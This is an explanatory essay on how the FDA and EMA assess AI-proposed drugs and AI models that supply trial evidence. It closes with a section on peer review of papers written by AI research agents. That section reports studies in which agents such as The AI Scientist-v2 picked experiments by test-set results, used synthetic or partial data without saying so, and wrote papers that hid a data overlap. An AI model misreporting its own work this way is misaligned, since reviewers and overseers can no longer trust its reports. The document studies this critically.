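Regulators have mostly chosen not to examine the AI models used to propose drug candidates, because trials are supposed to catch the bad ones. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for assessing AI models but excludes drug discovery. It covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision. A company can use a network to pick a molecule without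 following the seven steps, but the guidance applies if the company submits the same network's toxicity predictions to reduce the number of animal studies.

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, takes a similar view. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) says that AI in drug discovery can have low regulatory impact if poor performance affects only the developer. But if the results form part of the evidence submitted for review, the developer should follow the principles for non-clinical studies and check its models and data for problems such as bias against people with less common genetic variants.

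This division of labour is sensible for deciding whether a drug works. Randomised trials will reject most of the ineffective candidates a bad discovery model produces, whatever the reason they fail. But once trials in people begin, the model's poor performance probably affects more than its developer. If most of its candidates are worthless, volunteers take risks for nothing, and patients with no other options may spend their remaining time on a useless drug. Ethics committees review each trial before it starts and can ask whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. To answer well, they need some idea of how often the model's earlier candidates succeeded.

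It is unclear whether the FDA will revisit its approach soon. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among senior officials has left the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

### Substantial evidence

In 1962 Congress required companies to show that their drugs are effective as well as safe. The law defines the "substantial evidence" they must provide as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The definition does not mention how the drug works or how anyone thought of it.

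The FDA generally took "substantial evidence of effectiveness" to mean two convincing trials, according to its *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023). Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two independent trials. Two trials protect less well against this error if they share a flaw, so the FDA notes in its 2026 draft that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

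In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA may accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", meaning other evidence that supports the trial's result, such as animal studies, trials in related diseases or data on how the drug works. The law allows companies to obtain this evidence before or after the trial.

Companies must submit all evidence relevant to whether the drug is safe and effective, including unfavourable evidence. The FDA also expects a company that plans to run a single trial to explain why one trial should be enough. The company can do this even if it has no idea why a model proposed the drug.

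*Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) reported that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target, the molecule in the body that a drug mainly acts on, and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. These shares may have fallen since, because developers now usually begin with a target. They also depend on what counts as an explanation, since scientists may know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why that helps the patient.

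US rules require manufacturers to say on the label if a drug's mechanism is unknown. The label for lithium, which doctors have prescribed for bipolar disorder for decades, states that its mechanism as a mood stabiliser is unknown. The label for pirfenidone, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, says that nobody has established how it treats the disease. The FDA approved both because trials showed a benefit. An AI-generated candidate could be approved on the same basis, even if nobody can explain how it works.

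### How a known mechanism can replace a second trial

In June 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness, giving much more prominence to the option of a single trial with confirmatory evidence. The law firm Arnold & Porter calls this option the new default in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), and suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The guidance is a draft, and the legal standard has not changed.

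The case for the change rests partly on better biological knowledge. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) quotes Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, then senior FDA officials, as arguing that "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense" given advances in biology and trial design. That argument is weaker for a drug whose biology nobody understands, as the FDA acknowledges in the draft. If the starting probability that a drug works is low, for example because scientists poorly understand the disease or the drug's mechanism, a single trial at the usual 2.5% threshold may not be enough, for the same reason that a low base rate reduces the positive predictive value.

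The draft describes two main ways to rely on one trial. In one, a company pairs an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other controlled trials. Those trials might have tested the same drug in a closely related disease, or other approved drugs of the same class. To use them, the company usually has to show that the mechanisms are similar, which is difficult if it does not know how its drug works.

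Alternatively, the company can run what the FDA calls a highly persuasive trial. It typically measures an important outcome, such as death or irreversible harm, and produces a convincing result that holds across different outcomes and groups of patients. The early data that justified starting the trial may then serve as confirmatory evidence. A drug with no known mechanism can qualify this way, although it may have to meet a stricter threshold.

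Evidence about mechanism can itself also serve as confirmatory evidence, but only if scientists understand the disease well, know clearly how the drug acts, and show that it directly targets a major driver of the disease. The FDA gives the example of a disease caused by a defect in a single gene or enzyme, where the drug corrects the defect or its consequences.

The June revision seems to have made this option less prominent. The FDA's 2019 draft had a separate heading for a single trial with "strong mechanistic support". The 2026 draft gives mechanistic evidence as an example of the flexibility the FDA may apply in certain settings, considering how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The FDA has not withdrawn its 2023 draft, which discusses mechanistic evidence more fully, but said in its notice of the revision that it may take further action on that draft.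 Arnold & Porter suggest that companies ask the agency how far they can use mechanistic evidence for treatments that aren't limited to very small groups of patients.

### The plausible mechanism pathway

The FDA relies most heavily on mechanism when a disease is so rare that a randomised trial is usually impossible. *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) proposed a route to approval for treatments tailored to a patient's own genetic fault. The FDA then set out the details in another draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It mainly discusses gene editing, which changes a patient's DNA, and drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions.

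A developer has to identify a specific abnormality that clearly causes the disease and design a treatment that acts on the abnormality or on the biological changes close to it. The developer also needs good records of what happens to untreated patients. After treatment, the developer has to confirm that the drug reached its target or made the intended edit, and that patients improved.

The first trial in humans may also be the one that supports approval. Researchers can compare each patient's condition after treatment with their condition before it and with the usual course of the disease. If a disease always gets worse and a treated child steadily improves, chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is weaker when the disease varies a lot between patients, so the developer has to show that ordinary variation or other treatments could not reasonably account for the improvement.

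A well-supported mechanism can extend an approval to patients nobody has studied. Some gene-editing treatments use a guide molecule to find the faulty stretch of DNA, and developers can change the guide to correct a different mutation in the same gene. Under the draft, a company could test the treatment on one set of mutations and later add versions for others, as long as the treatment corrects the gene in the same way.

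The FDA has also introduced Rare Disease Evidence Principles, which likewise apply only to diseases with a known genetic cause. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in October the agency announced a plan to "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases.

### Does an unexplained candidate lose these shortcuts?

A drug proposed by an opaque model can still qualify for some of these shortcuts, because its mechanism can be known even when the model's rationale for proposing it is not. Suppose an opaque model designs the guide molecule for a gene-editing treatment. Even if nobody knows why the model chose that sequence, laboratory tests can show whether the guide finds the right stretch of DNA and whether the edit repairs the gene. The FDA's criteria concern those facts, so the developer could use the plausible mechanism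 pathway just as if a chemist had designed the guide.

A company could also begin phase 3 without knowing how its drug works and support its application with a mechanism that biologists work out later, because the law accepts confirmatory evidence obtained after the trial.

A drug whose mechanism is unknown cannot use the plausible mechanism pathway or mechanistic confirmatory evidence, and it would struggle to borrow evidence from other drugs in its class. It may still be able to borrow evidence from its own trials in a related disease. For instance, the FDA accepts that success against an infection in one part of the body can support a claim about infection in another part if similar microbes cause both infections and the drug is active against them. An antibiotic such as MP20, whose mechanism is uncertain, might qualify on that basis.

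A drug with a lower starting probability of working needs stronger trial evidence, and the extra trial size can be estimated. Suppose experts give one drug a 50% chance of working before its final trial, and give another, which nobody can explain, only a 10% chance. If the trial has 90% power and the usual 2.5% false-positive rate, a positive result makes the first drug 97% likely to work and the second 80% likely. To bring the second drug up to 97%, the FDA would have to lower the false-positive rate to about 0.3%. The trial would then need roughly 55% more patients, a substantial increase but a smaller one than adding a second trial.

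The most common case is probably between these extremes, where researchers know which protein a drug acts on but are unsure whether acting on it will help patients.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug of this kind and one of the most advanced examples of AI drug discovery. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue gradually makes breathing harder.

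Insilico used AI to help choose a protein to target and then to design a drug against it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) describes how the company's software ranked possible targets using biological data from diseased tissue and information from scientific texts. The researchers chose TNIK, an enzyme that helps relay signals inside cells. A second AI system then generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested a selection. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months.

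The rationale is therefore only partly hidden. Insilico can say which kinds of data supported TNIK and which enzyme the molecule should block, but nobody can fully trace how the models arrived at their rankings and designs. The team then tested the drug in the usual way. It reduced scarring in animals and was acceptably safe in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy volunteers.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the next trial, a small early test in patients known as a phase 2a trial. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in the groups taking the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% in the placebo group. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

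The secondary result that attracted attention was the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. This capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 patients on placebo.

The trial's result is encouraging but weak evidence. The difference is about 119 millilitres, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 245. The result is therefore consistent with the drug having no effect on breathing. It was also the best result among three dosing schedules, so it is probably an overestimate. The trial lasted only twelve weeks, while the disease progresses over years.

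An earlier drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, shows how misleading such results can be. It blocks autotaxin, an enzyme that researchers had good biological reasons to link to scarring. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, which Maher and colleagues published in 2018, lung capacity rose by 8 millilitres on the drug and fell by 87 on placebo. That 95-millilitre difference is close to rentosertib's. Two phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients then found no benefit. Ziritaxestat's developers could explain why they had chosen it, but they still needed phase 3 trials to find out that it didn't work.

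Rentosertib is now at the same stage. Insilico announced that the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026 in its phase 3 trial, which it described as the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Although the drug is known to block TNIK, it is unlikely to qualify for the FDA's mechanistic shortcut because scientists do not understand the disease well enough. The same would be true if a human chemist had proposed a drug for that target.

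### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

If AI-discovered drugs succeeded unusually often, a regulator or ethics committee could reasonably give the next one a higher starting probability of success. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) collected trial results up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* The usual comparison is with industry-wide success rates, such as those the trade association Biotechnology Innovation Organization published for 2011 to 2020.

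| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |
| Phase 3 | No estimate | 58% |

The large difference in phase 1 suggests that AI methods may be good at finding molecules that the body tolerates, but phase 1 mainly tests safety and gives little evidence of whether those molecules treat disease. Phase 2 gives the first real indication of that, and it has too few results to show an advantage. With 4 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

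The two columns also measure somewhat different things. In the industry figures, a drug counts as successful only if its developer moves it to the next phase, so a drug dropped for commercial reasons counts as a failure. Judging the same drugs by trial results alone would give a higher success rate. The mix of diseases also affects the rate, since cancer drugs fail more often than most.

People also mean different things by "AI-discovered". The label can cover a new molecule for a new target, a new molecule for a target that other companies had already validated, or an old drug with a new use. Drugs for validated targets and old drugs with a known safety record are more likely to succeed. If AI companies favour such projects, their success rate would be higher even if the AI contributed nothing.

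If the phase 1 and 2 rates held up, and AI-discovered drugs then did as well as others in phase 3 and final review, about 18% of those entering trials would reach the market, compared with about 8% across the industry. That would multiply the odds of success by about 2.6, which would help a company decide where to invest but is much weaker evidence than a single good trial provides. A fairer comparison would match each AI-discovered drug with others that entered trials at about the same time, for the same disease and with equally well-studied targets.

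## How regulators assess AI models that supply evidence about a drug

A clinical trial can test a drug without anyone having to trust the model that proposed it. But if a model helps produce the trial's results, the trial depends on that model's accuracy. For example, if a model misreads the biopsies used to judge whether patients have improved, the trial may reach the wrong conclusion, and later tests may not catch the mistake. Regulators therefore examine the model as well as the drug.

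According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. Companies use AI to replace some animal studies, analyse data from digital health devices, process reports of side effects and choose manufacturing conditions. The 2025 draft guidance, which does not cover drug discovery, describes how a company can show that a model is good enough for such a task. The guidance is not binding, and companies may propose another approach.

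### Context of use and model risk

The FDA recommends seven steps:

1. The company states the question that the model will help to answer.
2. It defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering that question, and says what other evidence it will use.
3. It assesses the model risk, ideally with the FDA's advice.
4. It plans how to show that the model's output is credible.
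5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. The company and the FDA decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

These steps establish trust in a model for only one purpose. For example, a network might predict toxicity well enough to help choose a starting dose, but its predictions might be unacceptable as the only reason to skip an animal study.

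Model risk combines two factors, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely the harm is. The FDA rates the two separately. Decision consequence doesn't depend on the model, because a wrong answer would do the same damage if a person had given it. A company usually can't make the decision less important, but it can reduce the model's influence by gathering other evidence.

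The FDA adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers can read the equations in such a model, which they cannot do with a deep network. The first three steps still apply easily to deep networks because they concern the decision, not the model's inner workings.

### Two worked examples

The FDA illustrates model risk with two invented drugs.

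| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| What the model does | Predicts each participant's risk of a dangerous reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Measurements of a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

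Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. The company now wants to send such people home after a dose, using a model to identify them from their baseline characteristics and laboratory results. Both factors are high, because nothing else informs the decision and a person the model wrongly classes as low risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

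Drug B is an injectable drug in multidose vials. An incorrect volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high too. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, which makes the model less influential and reduces the overall risk to medium.

How well the sample protects patients depends on how many vials an error affects. If a fault leaves half the vials in a batch underfilled, measuring 20 of them will almost certainly reveal it. If only 1% are underfilled, a random sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including one. The manufacturer therefore still depends mostly on the model for rare errors, and a "low" rating for the model's influence seems to understate it.

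The FDA lists several remedies for a model that is not credible enough for its level of risk. The company can add other types of evidence, test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, introduce controls that limit the harm, or switch to a different kind of model. Otherwise it has to revise or abandon the proposed use. For Drug A, the company might have a doctor examine each participant before discharge. This would reduce the model's influence only if the examination can reveal something about the risk and the doctor doesn't simply approve whatever the model recommends.

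### What the FDA asks for in place of an explanation

In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, so it asks for "methodological transparency", which means a detailed account of how the company built the model. For a high-risk model, the agency may want to know the inputs, architecture and parameters, where the training data came from, how people labelled them, and what the company did to prevent overfitting (when a model learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere). For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little information.

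The company has to justify its choice of modelling approach, training data and evaluation method, but the FDA does not ask it to explain why the model gave a particular output.

The company then has to test the model on independent data, such as data from a different clinical trial or health system. It reports error rates with confidence intervals, explains how closely the test data match the model's intended use, and says how it estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions. If a person will work with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together.

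For questions about a group of people, testing a model can replace an explanation fairly well. Suppose Drug A's model classifies 300 people in a test as low-risk and none of them has the reaction. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, so if the company sent home 500 people the model classified as low-risk, as many as five might have a life-threatening reaction. The FDA could decide that this is too many and ask for a larger test without knowing how the model classifies people.

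A model's test results are less informative about an individual patient than about a group. Suppose the model rates a woman as low-risk mainly because her liver test was normal, but her doctor knows the laboratory mishandled the sample. If the doctor could see that the rating depended on that test, she would keep the patient in hospital. The model's overall error rate gives her no reason to do so. An uncertainty estimate for each prediction helps in some cases, but it wouldn't reveal that the sample was mishandled if the result looked ordinary.

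An explanation could also help people foresee when a model will stop working. Without one, they have to monitor the model's performance. The FDA warns about data drift, in which new inputs gradually diverge from the training data, and recommends that companies track performance and decide in advance what would trigger a retest. Monitoring matters most in manufacturing, where a model may run for years.

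### Frozen models in pivotal trials

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets out more specific rules for pivotal trials, the late-stage trials on which approval mainly depends, in its 2024 reflection paper. The paper distinguishes "high patient risk", where an error could hurt someone, from "high regulatory impact", where an error could substantially affect the agency's decision.

When a company uses a model to analyse data from a pivotal trial, it has to document the model and all the data preparation steps in the statistical analysis plan, and freeze them before anyone learns which patients received the drug. If the company then makes a change that the plan did not provide for, the EMA treats the results as post hoc and will not accept them as confirmatory evidence, because a company that could adjust its model after seeing the outcomes could keep adjusting it until the drug appeared to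 work.

The EMA does not accept models that keep learning during a pivotal trial. If a company needs to modify the model, it has to ask regulators to amend the analysis plan. The agency does allow systems that sort reports of side effects after a drug is approved to keep learning as reports arrive, but the company remains responsible for checking their performance.

Before a company uses a model for something as important as a trial's main outcome, it should also test the model on data generated after the model was built, in a population or setting like the one where it will be used. Ordinary held-out data are not enough because information from them can leak into training unnoticed. The same patient might appear in two databases, or the developers might already know roughly how earlier studies turned out. The EMA says prospective tests are especially needed for "non-transparent models intended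 for use in late-stage clinical development". This fits the argument that testing on later data matters more when people cannot see what information a model has used.

If a model fails and the developer improves it, the EMA requires a completely new test dataset, because test data lose their value once a developer has acted on the result. For a high-impact model that it has not already approved for the purpose, the agency may also ask for the full architecture, development logs and training data. It encourages companies to publish their models before a pivotal trial so that outsiders can examine them.

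### When the EMA accepts a black box

The FDA does not endorse any particular technique, whereas the EMA prefers transparent models. But the EMA recognises that several of the best-performing types of model offer only limited insight into how they work. It may accept one of these "black box" models if the developer shows that transparent models have "unsatisfactory performance or robustness".

The developer then has to provide:

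- a general rationale for using the model
- details of its architecture and of how the developer tuned it
- its results in training, validation and testing
- a plan, written in advance, for monitoring it and managing the risks that come from its opacity

The EMA also wants developers to use explanation methods whenever possible, for the model as a whole and for individual outputs. It names SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. For models that read images, it suggests maps of the areas that most affected the result, so that people can check that the model relied on the relevant tissue. It recommends that developers discuss such models with the agency in detail.

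These conditions require a developer to justify using an opaque model, but a determined developer can probably meet them. The phrase "whenever possible" allows exceptions, and the paper sets no standard for how accurate an explanation has to be.

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly released ten short principles, published in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Most restate ideas from the agencies' separate documents. Developers should define a clear context of use, match the amount of testing to the model risk, keep traceable records of their data, and monitor and re-evaluate models on a schedule. They should also follow ethical values and existing standards, and involve experts in both the technology and its use. Tests should cover the whole system, including the people who work with it.

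Two of the ten principles mention explainability. Developers should consider it, along with interpretability and predictive performance, when they design a model, and include it in the plain-language information they give to users and patients. The principles give no guidance for cases where the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain. The agencies may have left that choice open on purpose, since the principles are meant as a foundation for later standards.

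### AIM-NASH

The agencies can also "qualify" a tool, which means accepting it for a stated use in any company's trials. AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, was the first AI tool that either agency qualified. The EMA qualified it in early 2025, and the FDA (2025) followed in December.

The tool scores liver biopsies in trials for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists grade each biopsy for fat, inflammation, ballooning (swollen liver cells) and scarring, and they often disagree. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the tool's two sets of neural networks. The first, trained on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists, labels every pixel of a slide image. The second, trained on grades from ten pathologists, converts the resulting maps into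 grades. During training, the second set also learned each pathologist's tendency to grade high or low, so that it could leave those tendencies out of its own grades.

AIM-NASH is only partly opaque. A pathologist can overlay the map on the slide and see where the tool found ballooned cells, but cannot see exactly why it gave a grade of 2 instead of 1.

In one of the main tests, PathAI ran the tool on biopsies from two trials kept out of training and compared its grades with the consensus of three pathologists. PathAI measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The tool would pass if the low end of the confidence interval for its kappa was no more than 0.1 below the average kappa between pairs of pathologists.

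| Feature | Tool and consensus | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Inflammation | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ballooning | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Scarring | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The tool passed on all four, but the comparison in the table favors it. A consensus reduces the effect of individual pathologists' quirks, so a competent reader will tend to agree with it more than with any single colleague. A later test, which the EMA calls the clinical validation, was fairer because it also compared individual pathologists with a consensus. The tool was no worse than they were on fat and scarring, and better on inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most.

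The evidence had some weaknesses. Only two biopsies in the held-out test had the most severe grade of inflammation, and all the validation data came from the United States. The opinion's summary describes the pass marks for an earlier internal test as predefined, but its detailed account says that PathAI had not documented them beforehand. PathAI also updated the software during the held-out evaluation and did not repeat the test, because the change counted as low-risk. The EMA accepted these weaknesses, probably because it was reassured by the later tests and by having a pathologist review every slide.

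That review is weaker than it sounds. Under the proposed workflow, the pathologist accepts the tool's grade if it is within one point of their own, and sends the slide for a second opinion if the gap is two points. Ballooning is graded from 0 to 2, so when the tool gives a 1, no pathologist can be two points away, and the grade stands unless there is something wrong with the sample or signs of another disease. The EMA noted the broader problem that final grades might come mainly from the tool. It advised companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use human grades for the rejected slides, though pathologists have rejected very few so far.

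Randomisation gives some protection against the tool's mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to treatment mostly blur the difference between the drug and placebo groups, which makes an effective drug harder to detect. It would be worse if a drug changed how liver tissue looks without improving the disease, because the tool might record an improvement that never happened. Testing the tool on different drugs is a partial safeguard. One of the held-out trials tested semaglutide, whose drug class was absent from the training slides.

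The EMA's qualification covers only the current, locked version of AIM-NASH, used with one model of slide scanner. If PathAI makes a major change, the tool may have to qualify again.

### Accuracy or explanation?

Both agencies accepted AIM-NASH mainly because it agreed with experts, and neither required a full account of how it reaches its grades. The philosopher Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) defends putting accuracy ahead of explanation. London argues that doctors have long relied on treatments whose mechanisms they did not understand, and that plausible medical theories have often turned out to be wrong. (The failure of ziritaxestat is a later example.) In his view, insisting on explainable models when opaque ones are more accurate would harm patients. He recommends that regulators verify a model's accuracy at a specific task and restrict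 it to that task, which is close to the FDA's idea of a context of use.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that people usually have to choose between an accurate model and one they can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that simple, readable models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Drug A's model would use such data, so a developer might struggle to meet the EMA's condition for a black box. The condition is easier to meet for images of liver tissue, where deep networks have a clearer advantage.

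A model can do well on an accuracy test and still have learned a pattern that would be dangerous to use in treating patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an example from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data had learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it on patients.

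The network could have passed any number of tests on records from those hospitals, because patients with asthma did survive more often there. Drug A's model could go wrong in the same way, because all its data come from people under constant observation. If nurses spotted early symptoms in some participants and treated them in time, the records would show no severe reaction, and the model would learn that similar people are safe to send home. Data from another trial with the same monitoring would contain the same flaw.

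London could reply that these models were tested on the wrong task, since they predicted what happens to patients in hospital when the question was what would happen to them at home. That is correct, but the only direct way to test the models on the right task is to send patients home, which is the risk in question. Doctors who could see how a model makes its predictions might notice the problem before anyone was hurt.

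Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch raise a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), arguing that patients cannot make an informed choice about treatment if their doctor cannot give them reasons for a recommendation. This objection is stronger in a clinic than in a regulator's assessment of trial data, although participants in the Drug A trial might also want reasons for the decision to send them home.

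The analogy with unexplained drugs is also limited because lithium has not changed in decades, whereas a model's accuracy can drop when a laboratory buys a new scanner. London's position is strongest when regulators can test a model under the conditions in which people will use it, and keep testing it as those conditions change. When they can't, an explanation may be their only warning that the model is inaccurate.

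### Where the rules stand now

The FDA has not finalised its draft guidance, as far as its public lists show. In June 2026 the drug centre's AI page still listed only the January 2025 draft. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026, includes final guidance on model-informed drug development in general but none on AI models as evidence.

The FDA is working on narrower topics. Its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) includes a planned draft on the quality of AI in drug manufacturing. In July the drug centre added guidance on checking AI-based software used in manufacturing and clinical studies (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The agenda covers only new and revised drafts, so it does not show when the 2025 draft will become final.

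Senior officials who have left the FDA include its commissioner, Makary, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh. Tala Fakhouri, listed in the 2025 draft as a contact for questions, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide effort.

Since 16 November 2026, the FDA has used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in all its official communications, as RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reports. The FDA (2026) attributes the change to an executive order and says both terms may appear during the transition. The new term covers the same systems as the old one, including simple models such as one that checks how full a vial is.

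## Peer review of research done by AI

Regulators can ask a drug company for a model's training data and development logs, and can withhold approval until they get them. But most scientific claims never reach a regulator. The main check on them before publication is peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few researchers in the field to read a paper and advise on whether to accept it. *Nature* made outside refereeing mandatory only in 1973 (Mo), and the practice developed when people did all the research.

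### What reviewers take on trust

Reviewers see a manuscript and sometimes the code and data behind it. They usually have a few hours to spend on it and do not repeat the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Reviewers therefore trust the authors to have done the work they describe, and to have reported any failed attempts that would make the result look weaker.

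Reviewers have some grounds for trusting human authors, who have careers to lose and can run only so many experiments in a year, which limits how many failures they could hide. An agent can run hundreds of experiments in a few days, and the person who signs the paper may not know everything it did.

Peer review was unreliable even before agents wrote papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions separately. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also miss specific errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

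### Faults that do not show in the paper

An agent can violate a reviewer's trust without anyone intending to deceive. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that carry out a whole study and write it up. They invented a task that could not have been in the systems' training data. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

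To find out whether the systems peeked at the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. A method that had not peeked should then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that it had. Neither system peeked, but both sometimes created synthetic datasets or used only part of the data provided, and their papers did not mention it.

Selection among experiments was a more serious problem. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score based partly on test results, so they favoured experiments that did well on the test data even if they had done badly in training or validation. A reader of the finished paper cannot tell how many experiments the system discarded, so she cannot correct for the number of attempts.

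The systems also made arbitrary choices. When they had to pick four datasets out of 20, they tended to choose the easier ones, on which earlier methods had scored well, or the first few on the list. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of performance measures, but the order in which the instructions listed the measures could affect which one a system chose.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such faults. It was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Given only the paper, a human expert might do better than the model, but couldn't notice discarded experiments that the paper leaves out.

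### The AI Scientist at a workshop

The best-known test of an agent's work under ordinary peer review used The AI Scientist-v2, one of these two systems. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and several universities submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

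Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that a fully AI-generated paper passed a standard peer-review process for the first time. They acknowledge that the standard for acceptance was fairly low. The workshop that reviewed it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so about two out of three typical submissions would have been accepted.

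The team had also selected the three papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) explains that the team picked three of about 40 ideas generated by the system, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. The team was open about this, and said that it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would. The one-in-three success rate therefore applies to papers that people had selected, and the rate for the system's unfiltered output was probably lower.

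The accepted paper reported a negative result. The system had added a penalty to a neural network's training, meant to help the network combine familiar elements in new ways, and found that it made little difference. When the team inspected the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. A network can answer repeated questions from memory, so the test may have been unable to show whether the penalty helped.

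The paper's description of the method was also misleading. The system had applied the penalty to the representations of the network's inputs, but the team worried that readers would think it had penalized the hidden states, the network's running memory of what it has read. One reviewer who recommended acceptance made this mistake in their summary. According to the team, the reviewers asked for a clearer motivation, other types of network and more realistic tasks. These requests were sensible, but none concerned the overlap in the data.

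### A conference for AI authors

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) tried the process on a larger scale at Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, which they describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They required an AI system to be the main author of every paper and asked the human co-authors to disclose how much of each stage the AI had done. Three language models reviewed the 253 complete submissions. Human experts then reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

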